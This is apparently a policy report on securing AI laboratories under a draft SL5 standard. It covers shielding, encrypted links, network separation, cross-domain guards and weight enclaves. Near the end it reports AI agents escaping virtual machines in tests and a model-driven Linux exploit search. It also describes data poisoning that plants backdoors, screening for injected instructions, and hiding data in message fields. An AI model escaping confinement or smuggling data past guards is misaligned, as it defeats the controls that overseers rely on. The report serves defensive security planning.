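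A government TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans for each SCIF and recommends any protection it needs. Builders may put metal foil inside the walls or fit a non-conducting section in a metal pipe so the pipe can't carry signals outside. Some SCIFs don't need shielded walls because signals fade enough before they leave the area the occupants control. Where shielding is necessary, the Intelligence Community advises including it in the original construction, since adding it later costs significantly more.

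NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures, calls for reducing signals by as much as 100 decibels at 10 gigahertz, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Walls built to the usual SCIF recommendations won't achieve that, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. The draft SL5 standard calls for this level of shielding around the server racks that process the most sensitive models, and ordinary TEMPEST measures for the surrounding area. A company would therefore not have to build an entire data center to NSA 94-106, but it would have to get power, cooling and fast data links into each shielded rack without weakening the shielding.

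Engineers call equipment and wiring red if they carry secret information in readable form, and black if they carry only harmless or encrypted data. They keep red and black cables apart because a signal in one can produce a weak copy in the other. A telephone line that runs beside a cable from a computer handling secrets might carry traces of the computer's data out of the building, even though the two are not connected.

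Thiergart and colleagues apply the same colors to whole areas of an AI company. Every system with network access to protected information must be in a red zone, while a black zone has no network path to that information. Both can be in the same building. A researcher in a red zone would have to walk to a black zone to check a public website or answer a personal message.

### What encrypted messaging leaves open

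People also discuss sensitive matters by phone from homes, cars and airports. In 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies. By the end of that year the White House had put the number of companies at nine. In November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that law enforcement agencies had requested under court orders.

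The following month CISA published advice for officials and politicians whom foreign spies were likely to target. It told them to assume that all communication on mobile devices was at risk of interception, and to use only end-to-end encrypted services such as Signal. With these services, the sender's phone encrypts a message so that only the recipients' devices can decrypt it. The phone company, the operator of the service and any intruder in the telephone network can't read the message, though they may still learn who is communicating and when.

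This protection ends at the recipient's phone, where the message has to be readable. Anyone who takes over the phone can see whatever its owner sees. In November 2025 CISA warned that several groups were using commercial spyware against users of messaging apps.

Encryption also doesn't protect a message sent to the wrong person. In March 2025, National Security Adviser Mike Waltz set up a Signal group for senior officials to discuss airstrikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen and accidentally included Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*. On March 15, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the group details of the coming strikes, which Goldberg could read without anyone breaking Signal's encryption. The *Guardian* later reported that a White House review had traced the error to Waltz's phone, where Goldberg's number was saved under the name of a government spokesman.

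The Defense Department's inspector general reported in December 2025 that Hegseth had sent the number of manned US aircraft and the times of their strikes over an unapproved network, about two to four hours before the strikes. The details matched information that the military had marked Secret. Hegseth had the authority to declassify it, but he broke department rules by using a personal phone and an unapproved app for official business. The inspector general concluded that this had put the mission and US pilots at risk, although no harm followed.

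The investigators also lacked complete records. Some messages had been deleted automatically, and the department could provide only part of the conversation, so the investigators relied on the version *The Atlantic* had published. Federal law requires officials to preserve such messages. Automatic deletion limits what an intruder who later gets into a phone can find, but it also removes the evidence an organization needs to find out what leaked and who received it.

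Waltz was later photographed using a modified version of Signal from TeleMessage, which archived messages for customers who needed records. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had obtained some customers' archived messages from the company. Archiving prevented missing records but created another place from which an outsider could steal readable messages.

### Messages inside AI companies

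In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the incident, that a hacker had gained access to OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's AI technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not make the incident public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. The public learned of the theft more than a year later. The value of the stolen details isn't known. The separation between the forum and the model systems evidently worked, but it did not protect the ideas employees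 had written in the forum.

Microsoft, which develops its own models and has run much of OpenAI's computing, disclosed a larger breach in January 2024. Russian state hackers had been reading a small share of its corporate email accounts since the previous November, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft initially found no evidence that they had reached source code or AI systems, but in March it said they had used information from the emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. Stolen emails can help attackers reach other assets because people send each other passwords, keys and descriptions of how systems work.

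Workplace chat systems usually don't have end-to-end encryption. The employer can read and search the messages, which it needs to do to investigate leaks or enforce compartments. The chat provider often can too, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list providers such as Slack and Notion among the vendors through which insights could leak. They require modern encryption for chat from ISL2 upward, but their example, transport layer security, protects messages only in transit to and from the provider's servers. A breach of those servers could still expose years of discussion. A company can reduce that risk by running the chat system itself, which adds work, or by deleting old messages, which leaves it with fewer records.

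### Rules for staff

RAND's rules for how staff communicate become much stricter as the insight security level rises. The table gives the main additions at each level.

| Level | Messages and devices | Rooms, remote work and travel |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | No sensitive insights by text, personal email or unmanaged apps; encrypted channels; central management of phones and laptops | Security training |
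| ISL3 | No personal devices for AI research; restricted email apps on phones; controls on copying and screenshots | Clear desks; protection against surveillance through windows |
| ISL4 | No insights on personal or unapproved devices; no outside devices in secure research areas; no wireless internet where insight work takes place | Soundproof rooms; radio shielding; remote work only from approved fixed locations; strict rules on foreign travel |
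| ISL5 | No sharing outside approved digital and physical areas | No remote work on insights; travel restrictions; living quarters on site |

The ISL2 rules would have barred a chat like the Signal one, but the Defense Department had similar rules and the chat still took place. RAND recommends supporting the rules with training and, where possible, technical controls. Managing phones centrally lets a company require encryption and remotely erase a lost phone, but it can't stop an employee from using a second phone to describe a confidential idea to a friend.

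The change from ISL3 to ISL4 would be hard on researchers. At ISL3, a team can discuss a training method in an ordinary office, as long as members use company devices and take care with their screens. At ISL4, researchers couldn't work on a train, because remote work is limited to approved fixed locations. They would also have to report certain relationships.

ISL5 limits work on insights and communication about them to approved secure places, so researchers couldn't discuss a protected method over dinner or from a hotel during a conference. The rule is partly a response to elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation toward useful information without revealing why. Conferences suit this technique because researchers go there to discuss their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret. ISL5's on-site housing resembles that of wartime Los Alamos, but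 AI researchers could easily find an employer who asks much less of them.

### Whether the walls are worth the cost

Among RAND's experts, some cybersecurity specialists were skeptical of soundproofing and shielding, while most intelligence veterans favored them. The study's ratings of attacks give the skeptics some support, since experts judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and employees who fall for deception. A spy who can recruit a researcher or log in to the company's chat system has little reason to record radio signals from across the street. Soundproof offices would also add little if researchers discussed their work at home.

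A state that can't spy by easy means still has the resources to try harder ones. The device in the Moscow embassy operated for years, even though the government that owned the building had professional counterintelligence staff. Nobody had to recruit an insider or break a code to use it. An AI company might never learn that someone had overheard a method, because a rival's sudden progress could also come from independent discovery.

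Both groups could be right about different companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce soundproof rooms and radio shielding at ISL4, the first level meant to stop ordinary operations by leading state agencies. A company whose staff still discuss secret methods on personal phones would gain more from stopping that first. Simple measures against watching and listening are easier to justify early. Clear desks and screen filters, for example, cost little compared with rebuilding an office. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers who were already inside the offices obtained sensitive information just by looking around in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. 3M, which sells privacy filters for screens, paid for the study.

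A company that expects to need the more expensive measures can't wait until a state attacks it to decide on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the isolated facilities required at ISL5 can take years to complete, because they involve specialized construction, accreditation and possibly coordination with the government. Manufacturers sometimes advertise prefabricated rooms as built to SCIF standards, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that such claims may be inaccurate. Accreditation is also specific to how a room is used, so a room accredited for quiet conversation and locked safes isn't accredited for amplified meetings and open storage.

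The government has a cheaper arrangement for occasional use, called a temporary secure working area. People may discuss or handle compartmented information there for less than 40 hours a month, but may not store it. The room needs no special construction, except that it must meet the sound rules if people will talk in it, and its accreditation lasts up to a year. An AI company could similarly set aside one soundproof, phone-free meeting room for discussing its few most valuable methods. The room would help only if researchers used it. The defense secretary had secure rooms and approved channels available but still sent the strike times from his own phone.

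## Encrypting the links between sites

A company that discusses its research only in protected rooms still has to move data between sites. A researcher in a San Francisco office may run experiments in a data center two states away, over fiber that belongs to a telephone company and passes through buildings the AI company doesn't control. The draft SL5 standard would treat both sites as parts of one air-gapped network, even though an outside line joins them. The network's isolation then depends on encryption equipment at each end, which has to keep anyone with access to the line from reading the traffic or adding to it.

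### From one site to the other

The usual equipment is an inline network encryptor, a box at the edge of a site that encrypts all outgoing traffic and decrypts all incoming traffic. It has one port for the protected network inside (the red side) and another for the line outside (the black side).

When the researcher asks a server in the data center for test results, her computer sends the request as packets, each containing part of the message and the internal addresses of the sender and recipient. The encryptor scrambles the entire packet, including those addresses, and adds a short code calculated with a secret key. It then puts the result inside a new packet addressed to the encryptor at the data center. Routers along the way need to read only the new address. The second encryptor recalculates the code and discards the packet if anything has changed. Otherwise, it decrypts the original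 packet and passes it to the server.

The two encryptors must first agree on a key. Stern (2026), in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, a presentation on US National Security Agency (NSA) rules, outlines the usual steps. Each side proves its identity with a digital signature, and the two use public-key cryptography to create a shared secret without having exchanged one beforehand. They then use that secret as the key for a symmetric algorithm, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Symmetric algorithms handle the traffic because they are much faster than public-key cryptography.

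### What an eavesdropper still learns

Someone who taps the fiber can't read the encrypted packets but can see which two sites are communicating, how much they send and when. Drawing conclusions from these patterns is called traffic analysis. In 1944 the Allies broadcast radio traffic for a nonexistent army group because they expected German analysts to learn from the pattern of messages as well as their contents.

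Two sites that train one model together would send each other large bursts of data at regular intervals. The size of the bursts suggests the size of the model, the interval suggests how fast training is going, and an unexpected pause suggests a failure. A rival watching this traffic could learn that a company had started a much larger training run months before any announcement.

Constant-rate traffic hides most of this. The encryptors send packets of one size at a fixed rate and fill them with dummy data when there is nothing to send. They encrypt the dummy data too, so an eavesdropper can't tell it from real data. RFC 9347, a 2023 internet standard, defines a way to do this. The method also makes it harder for a compromised computer inside the site to signal to someone watching the line by varying when it sends data.

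Sending traffic at a constant rate takes extra capacity. A link running constantly at 10 gigabits per second carries 108 terabytes a day in each direction, so if the staff need only five terabytes, more than 95% is filler. That matters little on leased fiber with a fixed price but could be expensive on a connection billed by volume. The company also has to set the rate high enough for its busiest hours, because raising it only when needed would reveal when those hours are. Even a constant stream doesn't hide the link's two endpoints.

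### Three grades of protection

US practice offers three main grades of assurance for this equipment.

| Grade | Who checks what | Layers of encryption | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | NSA certifies the device | Usually one | Classified information |
| Commercial Solutions for Classified | NSA approves the design, and laboratories evaluate the commercial products in it | Two, independent of each other | Classified information |
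| FIPS 140-3 | Laboratories test the cryptographic module, and a government program validates it | One per module | Sensitive but unclassified government data, and many private systems |

Type 1 equipment is built to protect government secrets, and users must account for each device. NSA (2024) gives separate guidance on algorithms for such "high-grade equipment" and for commercial products. Government contractors can get Type 1 encryptors, but an AI company without a suitable contract may not be able to.

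Commercial Solutions for Classified is NSA's program for protecting classified information with products that anyone can buy. NSA publishes the program's designs as capability packages. One design in *Capability Packages* connects several sites by sending data across an untrusted network through two nested, independent encryption tunnels. The connected sites must operate at the same security level, including both classification and compartments.

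The products are also tested. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) oversees the testing laboratories, checks their results and lists the products that pass (DoD Inspector General, 2025). A private company can buy from that list and copy the two-tunnel design. But each package's risk assessment is classified (FedTech, 2021), so the company may not know which weaknesses NSA found and accepted.

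FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the chips or software that perform encryption and hold keys. Its four levels differ mainly in how well a module resists physical attack. A Level 1 module can be software alone. According to Digi's *FIPS 140-3 Standard Explained*, a Level 3 module resists tampering, erases its keys if someone tries to open it, and requires operators to log in as individuals.

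Kiteworks' vendor guide *Why FIPS 140-3 Encryption Matters for AI Agent Data Access* explains that FIPS 140-3 validation confirms a cryptographic module's algorithms and key handling are correct, but not that the system around the module is secure. If an encryptor has a validated module but a badly written management page, an intruder could still take control of it through that page.

### Why use two layers

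Two layers of encryption keep a link protected even if one product has a flaw. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorized code in its firewalls that could have let an attacker decrypt the traffic they protected. A second layer from another maker would have kept that traffic unreadable.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two products has a 10% chance of containing a flaw an attacker can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so buying a second set of devices cuts the risk tenfold.

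But two makers may use the same software library, chip or random number generator. Let *s* be the chance of a flaw in the shared part and *p* the chance of a flaw in the part each company makes for itself. Both layers fail if the shared part is flawed, or if it is sound and both companies' own parts are flawed:

s + (1 − s)p².

If each product's total risk stays at 10%, a 2% risk in the shared part raises the chance of a double failure to 2.7%. A 5% risk raises it to 5.3%, and a 9% risk raises it to 9%, where the second layer adds almost no protection. One such shared flaw, Heartbleed in 2014, affected products from many companies at once because it was in OpenSSL, a free cryptographic library they used.

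The draft standard requires encryptors from different suppliers, which Thiergart and colleagues define as different manufacturers. Encryptors from two manufacturers could still run the same library, so the buyer should also ask each maker what components its product uses. The company can also create a common weakness by letting one administrator account or one key server control both layers.

An attacker who records the traffic has more time to break the encryption. To break into a live link, they need working attacks on both layers at once, before either maker issues a fix. With a recording, they can remove one layer this year and the other several years later, provided the flaws expose past traffic. If each layer had an independent 10% chance per year of such a flaw, the chance that both layers would be broken within five years would be about 17%.

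### The draft SL5 rules

Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryptors in series at each connection between facilities, with modules validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. They took the idea of using two suppliers from the "Rule of Two" in NSA's commercial program. A laboratory that follows their draft would therefore have a layout much like NSA's, but NSA would not have approved the design or installation. Thiergart's team lists as an open question whether Level 3 protects well enough against the most capable states or whether SL5 needs Type 1 equipment.

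The draft also requires physical protection for cables that carry traffic from weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models. Once this traffic leaves a red zone, it must travel through a protected distribution system of hardened conduit and alarmed cable routes. Anyone trying to tap the line has to get through the conduit, and the alarm or a later inspection should reveal the attempt.

Ordinary SCIF rules require such a system only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues extend the requirement to encrypted traffic. An intruder who can't reach the cable can't record packets to decrypt later, analyze traffic patterns, or send malicious packets to the encryptor.

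The draft presents guarded conduit as a measure for nearby connections. It is practical between two buildings on one campus, but nobody can run it along a thousand kilometers of leased fiber. The draft's wording leaves unclear whether a model's answer still counts as enclave traffic once it has entered the wider SL5 network. If it does, the rule, taken literally, would keep a model in a distant weight enclave from answering a researcher in San Francisco.

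Another open question is how to keep links working when encryptors fail. A secure encryptor fails closed, meaning that after a fault it blocks traffic rather than letting it through unencrypted. A link with two encryptors at each end therefore depends on all four. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four work 99.6% of the time, so the link is down for about 35 hours a year.

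A second set of four on a separate route would reduce that to around eight minutes. This estimate also assumes independent failures, but one faulty software update or expired certificate could stop both routes. The company can update the two sets on different days, but it still has twice as many devices to guard. It also needs a rule for outages, since staff under pressure to restart work may be tempted to run a cable around the broken encryptor, and an attacker could cause a failure to encourage this.

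### Managing the keys

An encryptor needs a long-lasting identity key to prove its identity and temporary session keys to encrypt traffic. Replacing session keys often limits what a stolen one exposes, but on a fast link they have to be replaced every few minutes. At 100 gigabits per second, a link carries 45 terabytes an hour, or more than 22 copies of a two-terabyte file of weights. To prevent any single key from covering a full copy, a company would have to change keys at least every 160 seconds.

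Faster links also run out of packet numbers sooner. Common encryption methods number each packet, and repeating a number under the same key can seriously weaken the protection. A 32-bit counter allows about 4.3 billion packets, which a 100-gigabit link sending 1,500-byte packets would use up in under nine minutes. Fast encryptors therefore need longer counters or automatic key changes.

Encryptors should generate new session keys and erase them after use. That way, someone who later steals an encryptor's identity key can't use it to decrypt recordings of earlier traffic, although they could impersonate the encryptor until the company revokes the key.

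The most sensitive part of the system is the certificate authority, which certifies each encryptor's identity. Anyone who controls it can make the real encryptors accept a false one. A company can keep the authority's main key offline and use separate authorities for the two layers. The draft standard emphasizes dual authorization for operations on keys that protect the most sensitive models. A company can enforce this by splitting a key so that no single person ever has all of it.

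### Preparing for quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that encryptors commonly use to agree on keys and prove their identity. Nobody has built one, but an eavesdropper can record traffic today and could decrypt it later if one is built. President Trump's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (June 22, 2026) cites this danger.

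RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography most need replacing, and NSA (2024) advises that using longer keys doesn't solve the problem. NSA's replacement set, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), uses ML-KEM-1024 to establish keys and ML-DSA-87 for general signatures. AES-256, a widely used symmetric algorithm, can still encrypt traffic.

The deadlines have recently moved. Stern gives the default dates for national security systems, which include most systems of the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, though some product types may have their own dates. The Hacker News (2026) gives the executive order's deadlines for other federal systems, for which the earlier target was 2035. *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, by the testing laboratory atsec, gives the dates for product evaluations.

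| Date | Change | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | New purchases must resist quantum attack | National security systems |
| January 1, 2028 | NIAP accepts only products that use CNSA 2.0 for every cryptographic function | New product evaluations |
| January 1, 2029 | NIAP stops adding products that fall short | List of approved products |
| 2030 | All equipment should be capable of resisting quantum attack | National security systems |
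| December 31, 2030 | Agencies must have changed how they establish keys | High-value and high-impact federal systems |
| 2031 | All systems should resist quantum attack | National security systems |
| December 31, 2031 | Agencies must have changed their digital signatures | High-value and high-impact federal systems |

The order also sets deadlines for government contractors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An AI company without government work can choose its own schedule, but the deadlines affect what it can buy. Encryptors approved under the old rules may stay in service for years, so a laboratory preparing for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has good reason to insist on CNSA 2.0 now, or at least on hardware that its maker can fully upgrade.

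The federal deadlines for keys come before those for signatures because a future quantum computer could decrypt traffic recorded in 2026 but couldn't retroactively impersonate an encryptor. Signatures still need early attention in hardware, because a device may check its software updates against a key that nobody can replace. Stern therefore recommends that new equipment have a quantum-resistant root of trust from the start.

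A link is protected only if both ends use the new methods. If 99% of devices on a network can use them, about 98% of connections (0.99 × 0.99) are protected. For a company with five sites, upgrading four protects six of the ten possible links. Stern points out that a partial upgrade does less to protect signatures, because an attacker can impersonate any device whose old credentials the network still accepts. A company therefore has to cancel the old credentials as well as issue new ones, which is much easier with five sites than with the Defense Department's worldwide network.

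How urgent this is depends on how long the secrets stay valuable. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed that a company should worry if the time a secret must stay safe, plus the time needed to change the equipment, is longer than the time until a suitable quantum computer exists. If a secret must stay safe for three years, the changeover takes four years and the computer is six years away, the last traffic sent under the old system would be exposed for a year. Many training methods lose their value sooner, but the weights of a model able to help design weapons could remain dangerous for much longer.

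A mathematical weakness in ML-KEM would affect both layers, even with encryptors from two makers, because it is CNSA 2.0's only method for general key establishment. This concern is plausible, since atsec reports that Anthropic's Claude weakened HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme. A company with a few sites could protect one layer by also mixing in a random secret key that a courier delivers to both ends, which an eavesdropper who broke ML-KEM would still not have.

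### Encryptor speed and training across sites

Modern encryptors can handle most work between an office and a data center. Five hundred researchers using 20 megabits per second each would need 10 gigabits per second. Viasat's KG-142, a Type 1 encryptor, handles 100 gigabits per second in each direction (200 in total), and companies also sell FIPS-validated encryptors that run at 100. Some optical equipment is faster, but buyers have to check which FIPS level each model has reached.

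Training one model at two sites is much more demanding. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network linking AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same training job. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their changes after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per change, each site has to send two terabytes per step. If a step takes ten seconds and the exchange has to keep pace, the link must carry 1.6 terabits per second in each direction.

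The company would need 16 parallel links at 100 gigabits per second each. Two layers of encryption at both ends of every link would require 64 encryptors, plus spares. This is affordable for a company that spends billions on accelerators, but every device needs power, keys, updates and protection from tampering. Encryption hardware typically adds only microseconds of delay, while light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber.

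Sites can also exchange data less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of accelerators trains alone for hundreds of steps before combining results. If sites exchanged data every 500 steps and each step took ten seconds, one 100-gigabit link could send the two terabytes in 160 seconds, about 3% of the time between exchanges. The original tests used models with fewer than half a billion weights, so they don't establish how well the method works for a model two thousand times larger.

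A laboratory that adopted the draft SL5 standard couldn't use these links to train across sites, however fast they were. Weight enclaves at different facilities may not have a direct network connection, and transfers above the outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. (Encryption between the chips inside a cluster is a separate measure.)

### Whether long links can be secured at all

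Thiergart and colleagues ask whether any long-distance link can be secured against a capable state, even with several validated encryptors in series. Such a state would probably try to get around AES-256 rather than break its mathematics. An encryptor is a computer that must accept packets from the outside line, and an attacker who takes over the outer one can then attack the inner one. A state might also tamper with the devices before delivery or recruit someone who manages the keys.

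Buyers of encryption equipment may not know who controls the company that makes it. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. The agencies had weaknesses built into the machines, which some customers used for decades.

The US government, however, sends its own classified information over long distances and has run the two-tunnel program for years, so its experts evidently think such links can be safe enough. They can support that judgment with classified risk assessments, Type 1 equipment and intelligence about foreign attackers, all of which a private company may lack. A company without that help can reduce its exposure by keeping weights at one site and sending only smaller, less valuable data over the link. This does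 less to protect algorithmic insights, because researchers in different cities have to share them to work together.

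## Separating networks and moving data across the gap

Encryptors can join distant sites into one protected network, but people on that network still need software, data and messages from outside. Governments have long dealt with this by running a separate network for each level of secrecy and controlling the few places where data can cross between them.

### One network for each level

The US Defense Department does unclassified work on NIPRNet, which connects to the public internet through gateways the department controls. The Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet) carries information up to Secret, and the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS) carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. All three offer tools such as email and web pages. An official who needs all three networks may have three computers at one desk.

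Type 1 encryptors let SIPRNet traffic travel over lines that also carry other data, so the networks don't need separate cables across the country. They stay apart through encryption, separate computers at each end, and strict rules about what may connect to what. An intruder who gets into an official's unclassified email can't move directly from there to SIPRNet.

But analysts on JWICS need news reports and weather data, commanders have to warn allied troops who can't log in to JWICS, and administrators need software updates. Each of these requires a path across the gap, which an attacker can also try to use. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy paper on protecting AI models, lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the routes an attacker might take.

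### The 2008 infection

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on the drive, and that the code spread undetected through unclassified and classified military systems. He called it the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time. *The Washington Post* reported in 2011 that the code had reached the classified networks SIPRNet and JWICS.

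The separation still helped. Code on a network without an internet connection can't easily contact its makers, and according to the *Post*, an analyst noticed the infection because the code kept trying to. Public accounts don't establish that any secrets got out. The cleanup took about 14 months.

In November 2008 the Defense Department banned flash drives and similar media from its computers. It relaxed the ban in early 2010, allowing approved, government-owned devices when there was no other way to move data. The operation also helped persuade the Pentagon to create US Cyber Command, which began work that year.

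These measures did more to stop malicious code from coming in than to stop secrets from going out. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet onto discs and gave them to WikiLeaks. In response, the department disabled writing to removable media on most classified computers. It allowed only a small number of machines to transfer data to unclassified systems and required two people to handle those transfers. In March 2011, officials told the Senate that about 12% of SIPRNet machines could still write to removable media because their users' work required it.

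### Carrying data by hand

In a careful transfer by removable media, one person requests the transfer and explains why it is needed, and a second person checks the files. Staff scan the files on a computer connected to neither network, write them to a blank disc, carry it across and record what they moved. They then destroy the disc or keep it under the stricter of the two networks' rules, because a disc that has been in a computer that holds secrets might contain some of them. Write-once discs are safer than flash drives, which contain small computers and can carry data back on the return trip.

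Having a second person approve each transfer helps most when the files are few and readable. Nobody can check ten thousand documents or a compiled program by looking at a screen, so the approval may amount to confirming a file name.

Removable media can also move a lot of data. A person who takes an hour to walk a two-terabyte drive between buildings moves data at 4.4 gigabits per second, so a laboratory that restricts transfers over its cables but lets staff carry drives leaves open the fastest way to take data out. Encrypting the drive helps, provided the people carrying it don't have the key.

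### The data diode

A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data pass in one direction only. A typical one has a light source on the sending side, a light sensor on the receiving side, and a fiber between them. The receiving side has no light source, so an intruder who takes over every computer there still can't send data back through the diode.

A data diode blocks the replies that ordinary network software relies on. A computer sending a file normally waits for the receiver to confirm each part and resends whatever is missing. With a diode, a computer on the sending side gives these confirmations itself and passes the file on, but it cannot detect whether the file arrived. Designers compensate by sending extra copies or error-correcting data. A ten-gigabyte file needs about 6.7 million packets of 1,500 bytes. If the diode loses one packet in a million at random, the chance that the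 whole file arrives is 0.13%. Sending every packet twice cuts the chance that any packet is missing to about one in 150,000.

A diode pointing into a secret network is a physical version of a rule that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalized for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Let L be the secrecy level of a person, program or file. Under their model, a program may read a file only if

L(program) ≥ L(file),

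and write to one only if

L(file) ≥ L(program).

Information can therefore move up to a more secret level but never down. This protects secrecy, but it allows malicious code to move up too. Kenneth Biba's model, from a few years later, protects integrity by reversing both rules, so that untrusted data can't reach trusted systems. If one network is both more secret and more trusted than another, obeying both models means nothing can pass between them. A laboratory that wants to protect its AI models from both theft and sabotage is in this position, so it has to make exceptions and have them checked.

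### The cross-domain guard

A cross-domain guard inspects data and allows or blocks its transfer between networks of different sensitivity. It works best on data with a rigid format. If a message reports a ship's position, for example, the guard can check that it contains a time, a latitude and a longitude in the permitted ranges. The guard then builds a new message from those values and discards everything else. For less predictable files, guards scan for classification labels, forbidden words and malicious code, and may require a person's approval before release.

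Even a rigid format leaves some room to hide data. If each coordinate has three more digits than the receiver needs, an intruder could hide about ten bits in each coordinate, or 20 per message. Thirteen messages could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The guard can prevent this by rounding the coordinates, but only if its designers anticipated the problem.

The National Security Agency requires guards to have redundant filters from independent developers, arranged so that data can't bypass them. NIST's catalogue of security controls notes that ordinary commercial products generally lack such high-assurance guards, so a private laboratory may have to commission one or get government help. The harder problem is that an AI laboratory mostly exchanges web pages, code, prompts and written answers, which rarely have a fixed format. A guard can check that a file is valid Python code far more easily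 than it can determine what the code is for.

### The SL5 Network and its weight enclaves

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues put one or more weight enclaves inside the company's air-gapped network, the SL5 Network. The enclaves hold the models that the company thinks need SL5 protection and every system that works directly on their weights. They are used for training, fine-tuning, answering prompts and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Less risky models can run elsewhere on the SL5 Network.

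Each enclave must stay within a single facility. The draft doesn't specify whether an enclave needs its own building or just a separate room or rack.

Enclaves run only programs on an approved list. Developers have to test each program with state attackers in mind and sign it cryptographically before anyone can install it. The draft also bans interactive coding environments, such as the notebooks in which many researchers write a few lines, run them and look at the result before writing more. An insider could use one to write a program that copies the weights and run it before anyone else sees it.

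The ban would be hardest on interpretability researchers, who need direct access to the weights and often don't know what they are looking for. If testing and signing took 20 minutes, someone who revised a program 30 times would spend ten hours waiting. A laboratory could reduce the waiting by approving a flexible analysis tool in advance, so that researchers could change its settings without submitting new code. But the more the tool could do, the closer it would come to the coding environment that the draft bans.

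Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, but the boundary lets approved code in and lets people and programs on the wider SL5 Network send prompts and receive answers. Each enclave is cut off from the outside world but joined to the rest of the laboratory by a controlled connection that limits outbound data. OpenAI's 2024 *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called "airgap" an underspecified term and preferred flexible isolation that would let AI systems work offline. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is much stricter, but its use of "air-gapped" is an example of the ambiguity OpenAI criticized.

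### Where AI experiments run

Models that carry out AI research write a lot of code that no person has reviewed. In Thiergart and colleagues' design, this code runs on the wider SL5 Network, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. Suppose a model in an enclave writes a program to test whether a different ordering of training data works better. The enclave sends the program to a confined machine, which uses it to train a small model and returns the results. Even if the program is faulty or malicious, the machine running it doesn't hold the laboratory's most valuable weights. Testing and signing every such program for use in the enclave would remove much of the speed that makes automated research attractive.

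Several virtual machines, or simulated computers, can share one physical machine, with software keeping them apart. AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software of this kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a mid-October run that used an unreleased OpenAI model. The system found 948 separate flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and showed that each could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. By the end of the ten-day scan and review, Linux developers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main code.

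The targets were standard desktop systems rather than hardened research machines, and taking control of a virtual machine isn't the same as escaping from it. But OpenAI's agents have also escaped from virtual machines in tests of the company's training environment. The draft lets a laboratory choose between physical and virtual confinement. For code written by the laboratory's most capable models, separate physical machines look well worth the extra cost.

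### How data gets in

Under the draft, all external data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Automated detectors screen it there for malicious code and for material meant to attack AI models, such as training documents that plant hidden behavior or text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions. The detectors must check text, images, audio, video and code, whatever their intended use, and apply stricter thresholds to riskier material such as training data. Data that passes can go on to the SL5 Network, and anything that fails, is ambiguous or can't be processed goes into quarantine.

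People then review the quarantined data and decide whether to release or reject it. They may check all of it or only a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work. Thiergart and colleagues' overview suggests that all external data gets human review, but the detailed control requires it only for quarantined data. The company also keeps samples of the attacks it finds and records which version of the detectors screened each item, so it can rescan old data when the detectors improve.

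Suppose a company brings in 100 million documents, and an attacker has poisoned 2,500 of them. The detectors catch 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones. The other 250 poisoned documents pass without review, while the quarantine holds 2,250 poisoned documents and about 100,000 harmless ones. Reviewing all the quarantined documents at five minutes each would take more than four person-years.

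A small number of poisoned documents carried across the gap may be enough to compromise a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in a language model. Larger models, up to the 13 billion weights they tested, needed no more poisoned documents than small ones. The backdoor only made the model produce nonsense after a trigger phrase, so the result doesn't show that sabotaging a model's research work would be as easy.

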